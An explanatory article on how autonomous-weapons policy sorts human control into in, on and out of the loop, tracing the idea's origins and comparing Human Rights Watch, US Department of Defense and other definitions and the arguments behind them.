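# Human in, on and out of the loop: how autonomous weapons policy classifies human control

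## What the loop is and where the idea came from

Militaries, diplomats and campaigners often use the loop model, which sorts weapons into three categories by what a human has to do before the weapon attacks. A human is in the loop when the weapon attacks only targets that a human has chosen or approved. A human is on the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets and nobody can approve or stop the attack.

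People use the model mostly in debates about autonomous weapons. States have held much of this debate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon. The legal background is the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

### The engagement cycle

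An attack takes several steps, and the loop model concerns one of them. Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying at a warship. The ship first has to find the missile, which means that its radar picks up a new object. Then it has to identify the object, chiefly from its speed and course. An object approaching fast is probably a missile. The ship tracks the object, continually updating its position so that a gun can aim ahead of it. At some point the decision is made to shoot at the object, which is called selecting the target. Engaging the target means firing at it. The last step is assessment, when the radar shows whether the missile is still on its way. If it is, the cycle begins again. Militaries also call the whole sequence the kill chain.

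The radar-guided Phalanx gun can do all of this alone. According to *MK 15*, the US Navy's public fact file on the weapon, it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of shooting.

Military services divide the sequence into different steps. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a long-range plan for drones, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where fixing a target means determining its location. The Navy's list for the Phalanx does not mention selecting a target, though the decision to shoot at one object rather than another must come somewhere between evaluation and firing.

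Whether a human is in the loop depends on that unnamed step. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines target selection roughly as the decision to engage a particular target or a specific group of targets. Under the directive, a machine may find, track, identify and rank targets, point them out to an operator, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as a human decides which targets to attack. So a weapon can automate nearly the whole cycle with a human still in the loop.

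### Control loops and chains of command

In engineering, a control loop is a system that keeps correcting itself. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Smith, 1967), a NASA volume subtitled "Man in the Loop", describes the general case. The loop compares the command with the system's actual output and uses the difference, called the error, to drive part of the machine in the direction that reduces the error.

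A person can do the comparing and the acting. A pilot who holds altitude by hand reads the altimeter, notes the gap between the reading and the altitude they want, and moves the stick. Engineers of the period took this literally enough to write the pilot into their equations. In a simplified version that Smith gives, the pilot's response to an error that varies at frequency $\omega$ is

$$Y_p = K_p\, e^{-j\omega\tau}\, \frac{T_L j\omega + 1}{(T_n j\omega + 1)(T_I j\omega + 1)}$$

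Here $K_p$ is how strongly the pilot reacts, $\tau$ is the reaction delay (normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds), and $T_n$ is the lag of nerves and muscles. $T_L$ and $T_I$ describe how far the pilot anticipates the error or smooths it out, and $j$ is the square root of minus one. Smith thought the pilot was an unusual component, because hardware reacts to the current error, whereas a pilot looks ahead to where the vehicle will end up if nobody does anything. But Smith still treated the pilot as a component, and the term "man in the loop" had no moral significance.

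In military use, command and control means a commander's authority over forces, together with the staff, communications and procedures through which the commander gives orders and learns their results. It also forms a loop, since orders go down, reports come back and new orders follow. Unlike a thermostat's control loop, though, it concerns authority and responsibility.

When people apply "human in the loop" to weapons, they mean that the human is supposed to be both a working part of the process and the person in charge of it. The engagement cycle is a control loop in the engineer's sense, because the ship's gun senses, acts and senses again. It is also a use of force for which somebody in a chain of command has to answer. Smith had already seen these two roles combined in the cockpit. Smith wrote that a man who is present has command of the system by convention, and that command requires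 adequate information to judge by and adequate means to interrupt the automatic controls. A person could easily be a component of a loop without having that information or those means.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation, the broadest of these words, means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for banning "killer robots", defines autonomy as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines AI as a computer's or robot's ability to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. It defines machine learning as the use of systems that adapt by drawing inferences from data, without explicit instructions.

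The line between automatic and autonomous is disputed. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist quoted by Human Rights Watch, draws it by environment. An automatic robot runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, like an arm painting cars, while an autonomous one works in open, unstructured surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors detect. On that basis, Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx gun as automatic. The Department of Defense's test is whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. By that test the Phalanx is autonomous, because it runs through the whole cycle by itself. The loop model is closer to the Department's test, since it also classifies weapons by the human's role and not by their surroundings.

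Neither test depends on whether a system uses AI. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx in 1980, aboard the USS Coral Sea, decades before modern machine learning. An even clearer example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an F-16 from its pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014, and it contains no machine learning or neural network. Software can also use advanced AI without being an autonomous weapon, as when it recommends targets to an officer who makes every decision.

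Writers on the subject often blur the distinction between AI and autonomy. In *The End of the Loop*, an argument for dropping the loop model, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) acknowledges the difference but then uses the terms more or less interchangeably. That is convenient for discussing new systems, but a rule that covered only AI-enabled weapons could miss an autonomous weapon such as the Phalanx.

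### From the cockpit to the drone

DiNapoli begins the history of the loop with a review of AI that M. J. Pedelty of the American University in Washington wrote for NASA in February 1965. The idea is somewhat older. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper, recounts how, between 1952 and 1954, psychologists and programmers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, simulated an Air Force radar station under attack to study how its crew behaved. Their work on "man-machine systems" already combined engineering with military command. In *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators*, a report for an Air Force laboratory, McRuer and Krendel (1957) looked for a mathematical description of the person at the controls. Five years later, in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, the same two engineers (McRuer and Krendel, 1962) wrote about a closed-loop control system made up of a machine and an active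 human operator.

Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, turned this into a division of the whole field, sorting control systems into those "without a human in the loop" and those with one. In Pedelty's view, engineers first get a system working with a human in it, then establish what the human does, then build machinery to do the same. They can remove the human if the machinery is precise and reliable enough; otherwise the human stays but has less tedious work to do. Pedelty's example of this halfway stage was the autopilot, which steadies the aircraft while the pilot navigates and watches for other traffic and bad weather.

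On this account, a human in the loop is a sign that the engineering is unfinished. One of Pedelty's research recommendations is headed "Replacing the human in the control loop". Present-day policy uses the same vocabulary but treats the human as the safeguard and removing the human as the danger. Pedelty came closer to the modern sense in a passage on data systems, which contrasted systems in which "man provided the final decision-making function" with systems meant to be completely autonomous. Pedelty did not think autonomy was near, and answered the question of whether AI was ready for immediate use in space science with an unequivocal "no".

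Two years later Smith reported that pilots had moved from stabilising the aircraft to being something like a "systems manager". Missile designers, by contrast, had left the man out from the start, and by 1967 they were removing automation to let one in. Engineers call the systems manager's job supervisory control. The human sets the goal, leaves the moment-to-moment corrections to the machine, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Smith pointed out that a pilot can take over a loop only after actively monitoring it, and that a pilot who has to monitor that closely might as well be an essential part of it. Researchers went on to grade how much of a task the machine had taken over, in numbered levels of automation. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and Parasuraman, 2013) covers this work in a short history of the field.

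Armed drones brought the phrase into military argument. The British air marshal Brian Burridge wrote that "we cannot take the human, the commander, the analyst" out of the loop, because the law of armed conflict leaves the final assessment of proportionality to a person. (DiNapoli, who quotes the remark, dates it to 2008, but the journal article it comes from appeared in 2003.) Planners were meanwhile considering greater autonomy. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2004 US Navy document that described future undersea vehicles able to find, identify and destroy an enemy entirely by themselves. In a 2009 plan, the US Air Force expected humans to move gradually from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would watch the machine carry out some of the decisions. It added that leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before machines could be given lethal decisions.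 The plan, since superseded by the US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), shows that the move from "in" to "on" was officially expected three years before there was a policy on the matter.

### Whether the loop is John Boyd's

The loop in the policy phrase is different from John Boyd's, though many officers will think of his when they hear "the loop" and could naturally confuse the two. Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned strategist, described combat as a contest in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes this cycle faster tends to win.

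The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering. McRuer and Krendel described a human operator in a closed loop by 1962, and Pedelty used the exact words "human in the loop" in 1965, in a review that does not mention Boyd. Both predate Boyd's OODA loop, which he developed in briefings from the 1970s onward.

The meaning of "on the loop" is less clear. The US Air Force plan of 2009 uses the phrase in two places. In the first, it describes supervisory control, which the planners expected good command and control to make possible. The second comes directly after a passage about Boyd's loop, in which the planners predicted that by 2047 technology would observe, orient, decide and act in micro- or nanoseconds. A reader of the plan could therefore take "the loop" in either the engineering sense or Boyd's. So Boyd's loop is best described as a later association, but it brings a different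 attitude to the human, because the time a person takes to approve something is a handicap in a contest of speed.

### November 2012

Two documents published in November 2012 settled the vocabulary. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which briefly defined weapons with a human in, on and out of the loop. They wrote that robotic weapons "are often divided" this way, so the terms were already in use. On 21 November, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which uses the terms semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons and doesn't mention a loop. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of terms one by one, and people have since used them interchangeably.

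A commentator on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva observed that people had been confusing worries about autonomous weapons with worries about drones, and that the three loop positions separated the two. A remotely piloted drone whose crew decides when to fire has a human in the loop, even if people object to it for other reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November 2013 the 117 states then party to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014.

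## The three positions and how they are defined

The two sets of terms that appeared in November 2012 rest on the same two tests. A human is in the loop if they must choose or approve the specific target before the weapon attacks it. Otherwise, the human is on the loop if they can stop the attack in time and out of the loop if they can't.

Suppose a gun that guards a military base against rockets has three settings. On the first, the screen shows an incoming rocket and the gun fires only if the operator presses a button, so the human is in the loop. On the second, the gun fires after five seconds unless the operator presses "cancel", so the human is on the loop. On the third, the gun fires as soon as the radar confirms a rocket, too fast for anyone to react, so the human is out of the loop. If the operator falls asleep, the gun does nothing on the first setting and fires on the other two.

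The words "must", "this" and "in time" matter in these questions. If the operator may pick targets but the software picks them whenever the operator does nothing, the answer to "must a human choose?" is no. Approving a mission, a patrol area or a description such as "enemy radar" is not the same as approving *this* target. If a stop button works only after the missile has hit, the operator cannot stop the attack "in time".

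The order of the two yes-or-no questions also matters. They have four possible combinations of answers, but the model has only three positions because the label "in the loop" applies whether or not anyone can call off the attack afterwards. Someone who first asked whether the attack could be stopped would have to put a homing missile that nobody can recall in the same category as a machine that selects targets by itself. People who use the model accept that whoever chose the target has already exercised the control that matters, and they look for a veto only when nobody chose the target.

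### The wording in 2012 and 2023

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* defines each position in a single line. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines its terms in a glossary at the end, with more detail on what a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself. The 2023 reissue, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, keeps the same structure but changes some of the wording.

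| Position | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Department of Defense, 2012 | U.S. Department of Defense, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects targets and delivers force "only with a human command" | Semi-autonomous: engages only individual targets or specific target groups "selected by a human operator" | Semi-autonomous: the same, but "selected by an operator"; "specific target group" now has a definition |
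| On the loop | Does so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions" | Human-supervised autonomous: human operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" | Operator-supervised autonomous: the same, without the word "human" |
| Out of the loop | Does so "without any human input or interaction" | No term of its own. It falls under "autonomous weapon system", which can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | No term of its own. The same definition, ending "by an operator" |

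The new text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out in a review. The 2012 glossary did too, so the old phrase "human operator" was redundant. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, found in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a set of notes on the new text, that the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon was unchanged.

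Other differences in wording matter more. Read literally, Human Rights Watch's out-of-the-loop category would be empty, because somebody has to switch a weapon on and give it something to look for, which is human input. The Department's definition avoids this problem with the words "once activated" and "further", which limit it to what a person still has to do after activation.

The Department's two main definitions overlap, though. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone whose software could pick its own targets, but whose users always approve each one, fits both definitions. In the online law and security journal Just Security, Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) observes that militaries field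 some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although the weapons could operate fully autonomously.

Under the 2023 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from review by senior officials only if the Department does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Scharre read this as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review. In the loop model, an operator can move the base's gun from "in" to "on" by turning a switch, but for review purposes the Department has to consider all of the gun's settings together.

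The definition of target selection also changed. In 2012 it was the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 it became the "identification" of a target "for engagement". Both versions allow the machine in a semi-autonomous weapon to identify *potential* targets, so the newer wording distinguishes identifying something an operator might attack from identifying something to attack. The drafters probably meant no change, since "for engagement" still implies a decision. But "determination" was the clearer word, because software that labels an object a hostile tank and puts it at the top of a list comes close to identifying it for engagement.

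### Two ways of counting supervised weapons

The word "autonomous" is the most likely to mislead a reader. In ordinary debate it often means that no human is involved, but the directive also applies it to weapons that an operator watches and can stop. The Department classes a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without a human's approval. Autonomous weapons that an operator can stop form a named subgroup, but the Department has no separate name for those that nobody can stop.

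Human Rights Watch noted this overlap when it matched the two sets of terms in 2013. The overlap matters because both versions of the directive exempt from the senior review certain supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles. A reader who took "autonomous" to mean "out of the loop" would wrongly think that the United States puts all its autonomous weapons through that review, because the US definition of "autonomous" includes the exempt weapons.

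Human Rights Watch proposed a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", by which it meant all out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Suppose one operator is watching fifty drones, each of which needs two seconds to attack. If the operator has a working stop button, the designers could argue that the drones are operator-supervised, but Human Rights Watch would very likely call them fully autonomous.

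Human Rights Watch has a good reason for classifying weapons by the supervision they actually receive. If a stop button and a person in a chair were enough, a military could get round a ban by adding them. The drawback is that nobody can classify a weapon from its design alone. An inspector would need to know how many attacks one person supervises, how long each takes and what the person can see, and the same drones could change category when their operator has more attacks to supervise. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch criticised the Department for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, and asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet that standard. Its own phrase about limited supervision is open to the same question, because it did not set a threshold.

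Human Rights Watch did not apply its test to every weapon with little supervision. *Losing Humanity* describes defence systems against rockets and missiles in which the human, if involved at all, has only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Human Rights Watch said it did not envision the proposed ban covering these systems, although they look like strong candidates on the limited-supervision test alone. It reasoned that they are automatic rather than autonomous by Sharkey's test of a structured environment, and so seemed easier to control. Whether a weapon falls under the proposed ban therefore depends partly on the human's position and partly on the weapon's surroundings.

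Under the Department's definition, an operator can intervene in time even after an attack has begun. A supervised weapon is one designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose the base's gun mistakes a friendly helicopter for a rocket, and the operator stops it after the first burst, which misses. The operator didn't prevent the attack, but the gun still meets the definition because the damage stayed acceptable. Because the definition concerns how a weapon is designed, a weapon also still meets it when the operator is distracted or the radio link is jammed. Yet if the weapon keeps attacking after the link fails, nobody is on the loop at that moment.

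### The missile that nobody can recall

A crew can fire a "fire and forget" missile and turn to something else, because the missile guides itself to the target. Some homing missiles lock on to the target only after launch. The crew fires towards the target's expected position, and when the missile gets there, the sensor in its nose, called the seeker, switches on and searches for something to home in on. The area in which the seeker can detect a target at that moment is called its acquisition basket.

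Such a missile finishes its attack without further intervention, and often nobody could intervene. The Department still classes it as semi-autonomous, because an autonomous weapon under the directive must both select and engage targets, and here a human selected them. This classification applies only if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the basket when the seeker switches on are those an operator selected.

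The crew therefore carries out its choice of target through aim and timing. Before firing at a warship, it has to estimate where the ship will be when the missile arrives, how far it could have moved and what else might be nearby. If a ferry has sailed into the basket in the meantime, the missile may hit the ferry. Under the directive, this would be an unintended engagement, but it would not make the missile an autonomous weapon. The word "maximize" also sets no numerical threshold. The best available procedure might leave a one per cent or a twenty per cent chance that something other than the target is in the basket.

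Under these definitions, an operator can have less power over a semi-autonomous missile in flight than over an autonomous gun with a stop button. The defence of the Department's arrangement is that the missile's crew made a judgment about a particular ship in circumstances they knew, which the gun's supervisor may not have had time to do. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, and nobody thinks of a shell as choosing its target. (The directive doesn't cover unguided munitions.) The objection is that the scene may change during the flight. It is probably much the same after thirty seconds, but it may not be after an hour. The definition sets no limit on the time between the crew's judgment and the strike, although a separate rule requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time their commanders and operators intended.

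The 2012 directive applied the same reasoning to armed drones and other unmanned platforms that lose contact with their operators. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on such a platform would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 text no longer contains this rule, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, because a weapon designed to start choosing targets when communications fail would have an autonomous mode.

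### Specific target groups

Both versions of the directive let an operator select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. The Department did not define the phrase in 2012, and Human Rights Watch paraphrased it in 2013 as "types of targets". On that reading, an operator could tell a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, and the drone could search for hours and still count as semi-autonomous.

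The 2023 directive defines a specific target group as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank. Scharre wrote that the phrase had caused "considerable confusion" while it was undefined. He considered the new definition the most significant clarification in the directive, because it directly affects how much autonomy a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous.

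The distinction is between selecting particular targets and selecting a type of target. An operator who selects "those six tanks on the north road" has information about six actual vehicles, including where they are and perhaps what is next to them. If the operator instead selects "tanks of this model", they don't know how many vehicles fit the description or whether one is parked beside a school, so only the first operator can weigh the likely harm to civilians around each target.

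Even when an operator selects the target group, a semi-autonomous weapon may rank the targets within it. Software that sends four drones against six tanks can decide which four to hit without a human approving that choice. A human can therefore be in the loop without having picked the individual vehicle that the weapon destroys. How much this matters depends on how large and spread out the group is, and the definition limits neither. Tan infers from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, but finds that the Department hasn't made clear how tightly bounded a group must be.

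### The formation that scatters

Tan tests the definition with a hypothetical case. Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. At launch the order seems to satisfy the definition, since a particular formation of tanks is one of the Department's examples. But by the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up and the tanks have gone to look for cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may now search the area for the individual tanks.

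On one reading of the definition, the operator selected a particular set of tanks, and "formation" was only a way to identify them. Each tank remains selected wherever it drives, just as a warship does when it changes course. Finding the tanks again would then be tracking and identification, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself.

On another reading, the operator selected the formation as a whole. The Department's examples are all groups that move or operate together, and "discrete" suggests something that stands apart from its surroundings. When the tanks disperse, the discrete group no longer exists. A swarm that then searches the area for tanks is looking for a type of target, which the definition excludes.

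The text supports both readings because it defines what a group is when an operator selects it, but not when it stops being a group. The facts can make one reading more plausible. If a reconnaissance drone followed every tank from the moment of selection, the swarm could tell these tanks from any others, and the claim that a human chose them is strong. If the swarm has only a picture from before the launch, it can probably recognise a tank but not tell whether it is one of those selected. In practice it would then attack any tank it found, whatever the order. This might still produce the right result if no other tanks were nearby, but the swarm could also attack a tank from another unit, or one whose crew is trying to surrender.

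Information about a moving target quickly goes out of date. A tank that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour across country could travel 10 kilometres in any direction in the twenty minutes before launch alone, so it might be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so forty minutes would make it about 1,257 square kilometres. A homing missile that locks on after launch raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If procedures can make it likely that only the chosen ship is in the seeker's basket, one could argue that a small enough search area does the same for the tanks. The definition doesn't specify when the area is too large for that argument.

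Limiting the search area doesn't settle whether a human selected the swarm's targets either. The 2023 directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If the commander meant to hit a column on one road, the swarm should stop or get further input once the tanks have left the road. If the commander meant to destroy those tanks anywhere within ten kilometres during the next hour, the search is within bounds. But the rule applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Scharre read it as meaning that the Department can't field autonomous weapons without limits of time and place. A swarm that stays within those limits could therefore be either kind.

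If the radio link works, the simplest answer is for the swarm to send back pictures and for an operator to select the tanks again one by one. The case is harder if the enemy is jamming the link. The old rule on lost communications wouldn't have helped, because it let a weapon engage only targets that an operator had previously selected, and the dispute is over whether anyone had selected the scattered tanks.

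The two-question test has the same problem, so the Department's drafting is not solely to blame. If a human approved an attack on the formation, the test does not settle whether that approval covers a tank that is now alone under some trees. Human Rights Watch's definition does not settle this either, because it requires "a human command" but does not specify how many targets one command can cover.

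Tan raised the case after a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, as explained in *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The classification affects whether such a swarm needs senior approval before the military can develop and field it. Tan was also concerned about responsibility. Sending the swarm after the separate tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation. If its attack then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

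## Why the model measures autonomy by missing human oversight

Tan's swarm is hard to classify because it isn't clear what a human selected. How capable the drones are makes no difference, because the loop model measures autonomy only by missing human oversight. "Autonomous" has other meanings too, which is why a machine that can recognise a camouflaged tank sounds more autonomous than one that can't.

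### Three dimensions of autonomy

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy. The first is the human-machine command-and-control relationship, which the three loop positions describe. The second is the machine's complexity. People tend to call a toaster or a tripwire "automatic" because it responds mechanically to a simple input. "Automated" usually describes a system that follows more elaborate rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves, so that nobody can predict their behaviour just by reading the code. The third dimension is the type of function the machine performs. A mine and a toaster are alike on the first two dimensions, since both work by a simple switch and run without a human once set, but they differ on the third because a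 mine can kill people.

These dimensions are independent. A landmine is a very simple weapon, but the human is out of the loop because nobody can approve or stop the explosion. A drone might navigate by itself, dodge missiles and recognise vehicles with the latest machine learning, and still have a human in the loop because its crew approves every target.

Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen took up the scheme in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They favoured examining autonomy by function and thought it imprecise, if not meaningless, to call a whole system autonomous, because what matters is which tasks it does alone. Autonomous targeting is a greater concern than autonomous navigation, which may carry little risk. Human control can also differ between functions and change during a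 mission.

The loop model is compatible with this. Its users consider one function, selecting and engaging targets, and measure only the human's relationship to the machine while it performs that function. They don't measure complexity. Sharkey's test of structured surroundings does, which is why it classifies the Phalanx differently from the Department of Defense's test.

### Why policy settled on the human

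States in the CCW considered setting a technical threshold for autonomy but saw problems with it. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quote the 2018 report of the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts. The group pointed out that autonomy is a spectrum, that understanding of it shifts as technology advances, and that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. The group considered a focus on the human element necessary for dealing with accountability and responsibility.

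The group's later *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) likewise describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. States had reached only provisional consensus on this text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants the group's July 2026 report to keep the description. The ICRC (2026) called it workable and principled, and urged states not to reduce its scope.

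### The argument from responsibility

If an attack unlawfully kills civilians, someone should have to answer for it. The laws of war place duties on states and people, and a court can't punish a machine. When a human chose the target, investigators can ask what that person knew and whether it was reasonable to fire. When the weapon chose the target, the person who launched the weapon may not have known what it would attack, and its engineers may not have foreseen the situation. Scholars call this a responsibility gap. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. If that is right, it makes sense to classify weapons by whether they lack human oversight.

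States disagree about whether the gap exists. Al-Monitor (2026) reported, from a Reuters interview with the chair of the CCW group, that Russia and the United States are among those that think existing law suffices. Others want new rules to close the gap. Britain's 2024 submission to the United Nations, *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, denies that there is a gap. It argues that states remain responsible for the unlawful use of weapons and that the law doesn't allow anyone to transfer accountability to a machine. This is a good answer for states, but the worry is mostly about individuals, and a prosecutor can't identify the accountable person just from a rule that no machine can be accountable.

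Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, has a better reply in *Command Responsibility*. He points out that commanders already answer for violence they did not individually authorise. They control the operation through planning, training, rules of engagement and limits on where and when their forces fight, without controlling every shot. The law can hold them liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the situation and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. Miller would therefore require that commanders understand what an autonomous weapon can and can't do, can limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and can investigate when it does something unexpected. A weapon with no human in or on the loop could meet all of these conditions.

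The comparison between weapons and subordinates is the weak point. A court can try a soldier who commits a crime, and the commander's liability is in addition to the soldier's. A weapon does not commit crimes, so the commander may be the only person left to blame, and their liability then depends heavily on what they "should have known". That test may not be met if nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did.

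In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp, then a law student, argue that commanders who cannot turn a weapon off cannot be held responsible when it goes astray, and they compare such failures to unforeseeable weather. Taken strictly, this would also excuse gunners, who cannot recall a shell after firing it. The important difference is surely that a gunner can predict roughly where a shell will land. Landmines are predictable in a similar way. No human is in the loop when one explodes, yet whoever ordered or laid the minefield is fairly clearly responsible for it. The responsibility argument therefore depends on predictability at least as much as on human absence, and predictability is closer to the complexity dimension, which the loop model leaves out. The loop still provides useful evidence, because a record of who approved a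 target gives investigators somewhere to start.

### The argument from dignity

According to the argument from dignity, letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity. A weapon that never hit a civilian would be just as objectionable, so Taddeo and Blanchard describe the problem as independent of the technology's sophistication. They quote Amoroso and Tamburrini, who say human control should stop malfunctions from harming civilians, make it possible to assign legal responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. Meeting the last requirement depends on whether a human decides, however capable the machine is.

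One reply is that machines can now reason well enough. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. He has since changed his mind, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал* ("Robots with morals"), which cites an interview with The Guardian. He now thinks that AI can weigh whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians would die, and that a machine could attack in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning, though still under some human oversight. His argument responds to the worry that machines will decide badly, but people who object to machines deciding at all could accept it without changing their minds.

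A more effective reply is to deny that the machine decides anything. Israel did this in a 2018 statement to the CCW group, insisting that humans always make the decision. On this view, the person who launches a weapon with a description of its targets has made the moral decision, and the software only carries it out. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider the soldiers in it one by one, and few people think the shelling is wrong for that reason. Defenders of the dignity argument need to explain why a human decision about the trench is enough for a shell but not for a weapon that searches the trench for soldiers.

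They could answer that the crew at least decided to attack the people in that trench, whereas a searching weapon may pick out individuals nobody had in mind. This answer is persuasive for a weapon that searches a province for a day, but much less so for one that searches a single trench for a minute, even though a human may be out of the loop in both cases.

Even if the dignity argument succeeds, it justifies human oversight only when a weapon kills people, whereas the loop model measures oversight whatever the target. Nobody's dignity is at stake when a Phalanx destroys an unmanned missile, but the model would put the Phalanx in the same category as a gun that shot at people under the same supervision.

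### The argument that the test fits any technology

A test based on the human's role doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. Officials can apply it to a gun from 1980 or to a drone that runs a neural network. With a capability threshold, they would have to agree on how to measure machine intelligence and then revise the threshold as engineers made progress.

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee recommended that Britain adopt a "technology-agnostic" definition, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. The government refused to adopt any official definition. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK government objected that the proposed wording concerns what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it.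 A ban might therefore cover systems because of their "underlying system potential", even if they can't behave autonomously in practice. The government also feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons.

The objection about potential is fair, but it is an objection to the word "can", and drafters could instead define weapons by how militaries use them. Taddeo and Blanchard raise a more basic problem, which is that a technology-neutral definition leaves out learning. A weapon with fixed rules and a weapon that keeps adapting get the same label if neither needs a human, but the adapting one is harder to predict and to approve. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and a weapon that goes on learning afterwards is no longer quite the one they reviewed.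 Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions and found that only the French and Chinese ones included learning.

Their own definition separates autonomy from control. An autonomous weapon must be able to change its internal state in pursuit of a goal, and to identify, select or attack a target, without another agent's direct intervention. It need not be able to learn. A military can operate such a weapon with a human in, on or out of the loop, so the loop describes how people use the weapon rather than whether it is autonomous. The drone whose crew approves every target could be autonomous, while a landmine, which only reacts to a trigger, would not be. This fits ordinary speech better than the loop model does. It would also make the British government's complaint about potential more pressing, since the definition includes weapons that people keep under close control.

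### The British and Chinese definitions

For years the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight, although a human might still be present. In 2016 Britain told the CCW that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what a commander intended and, perhaps more importantly, why.

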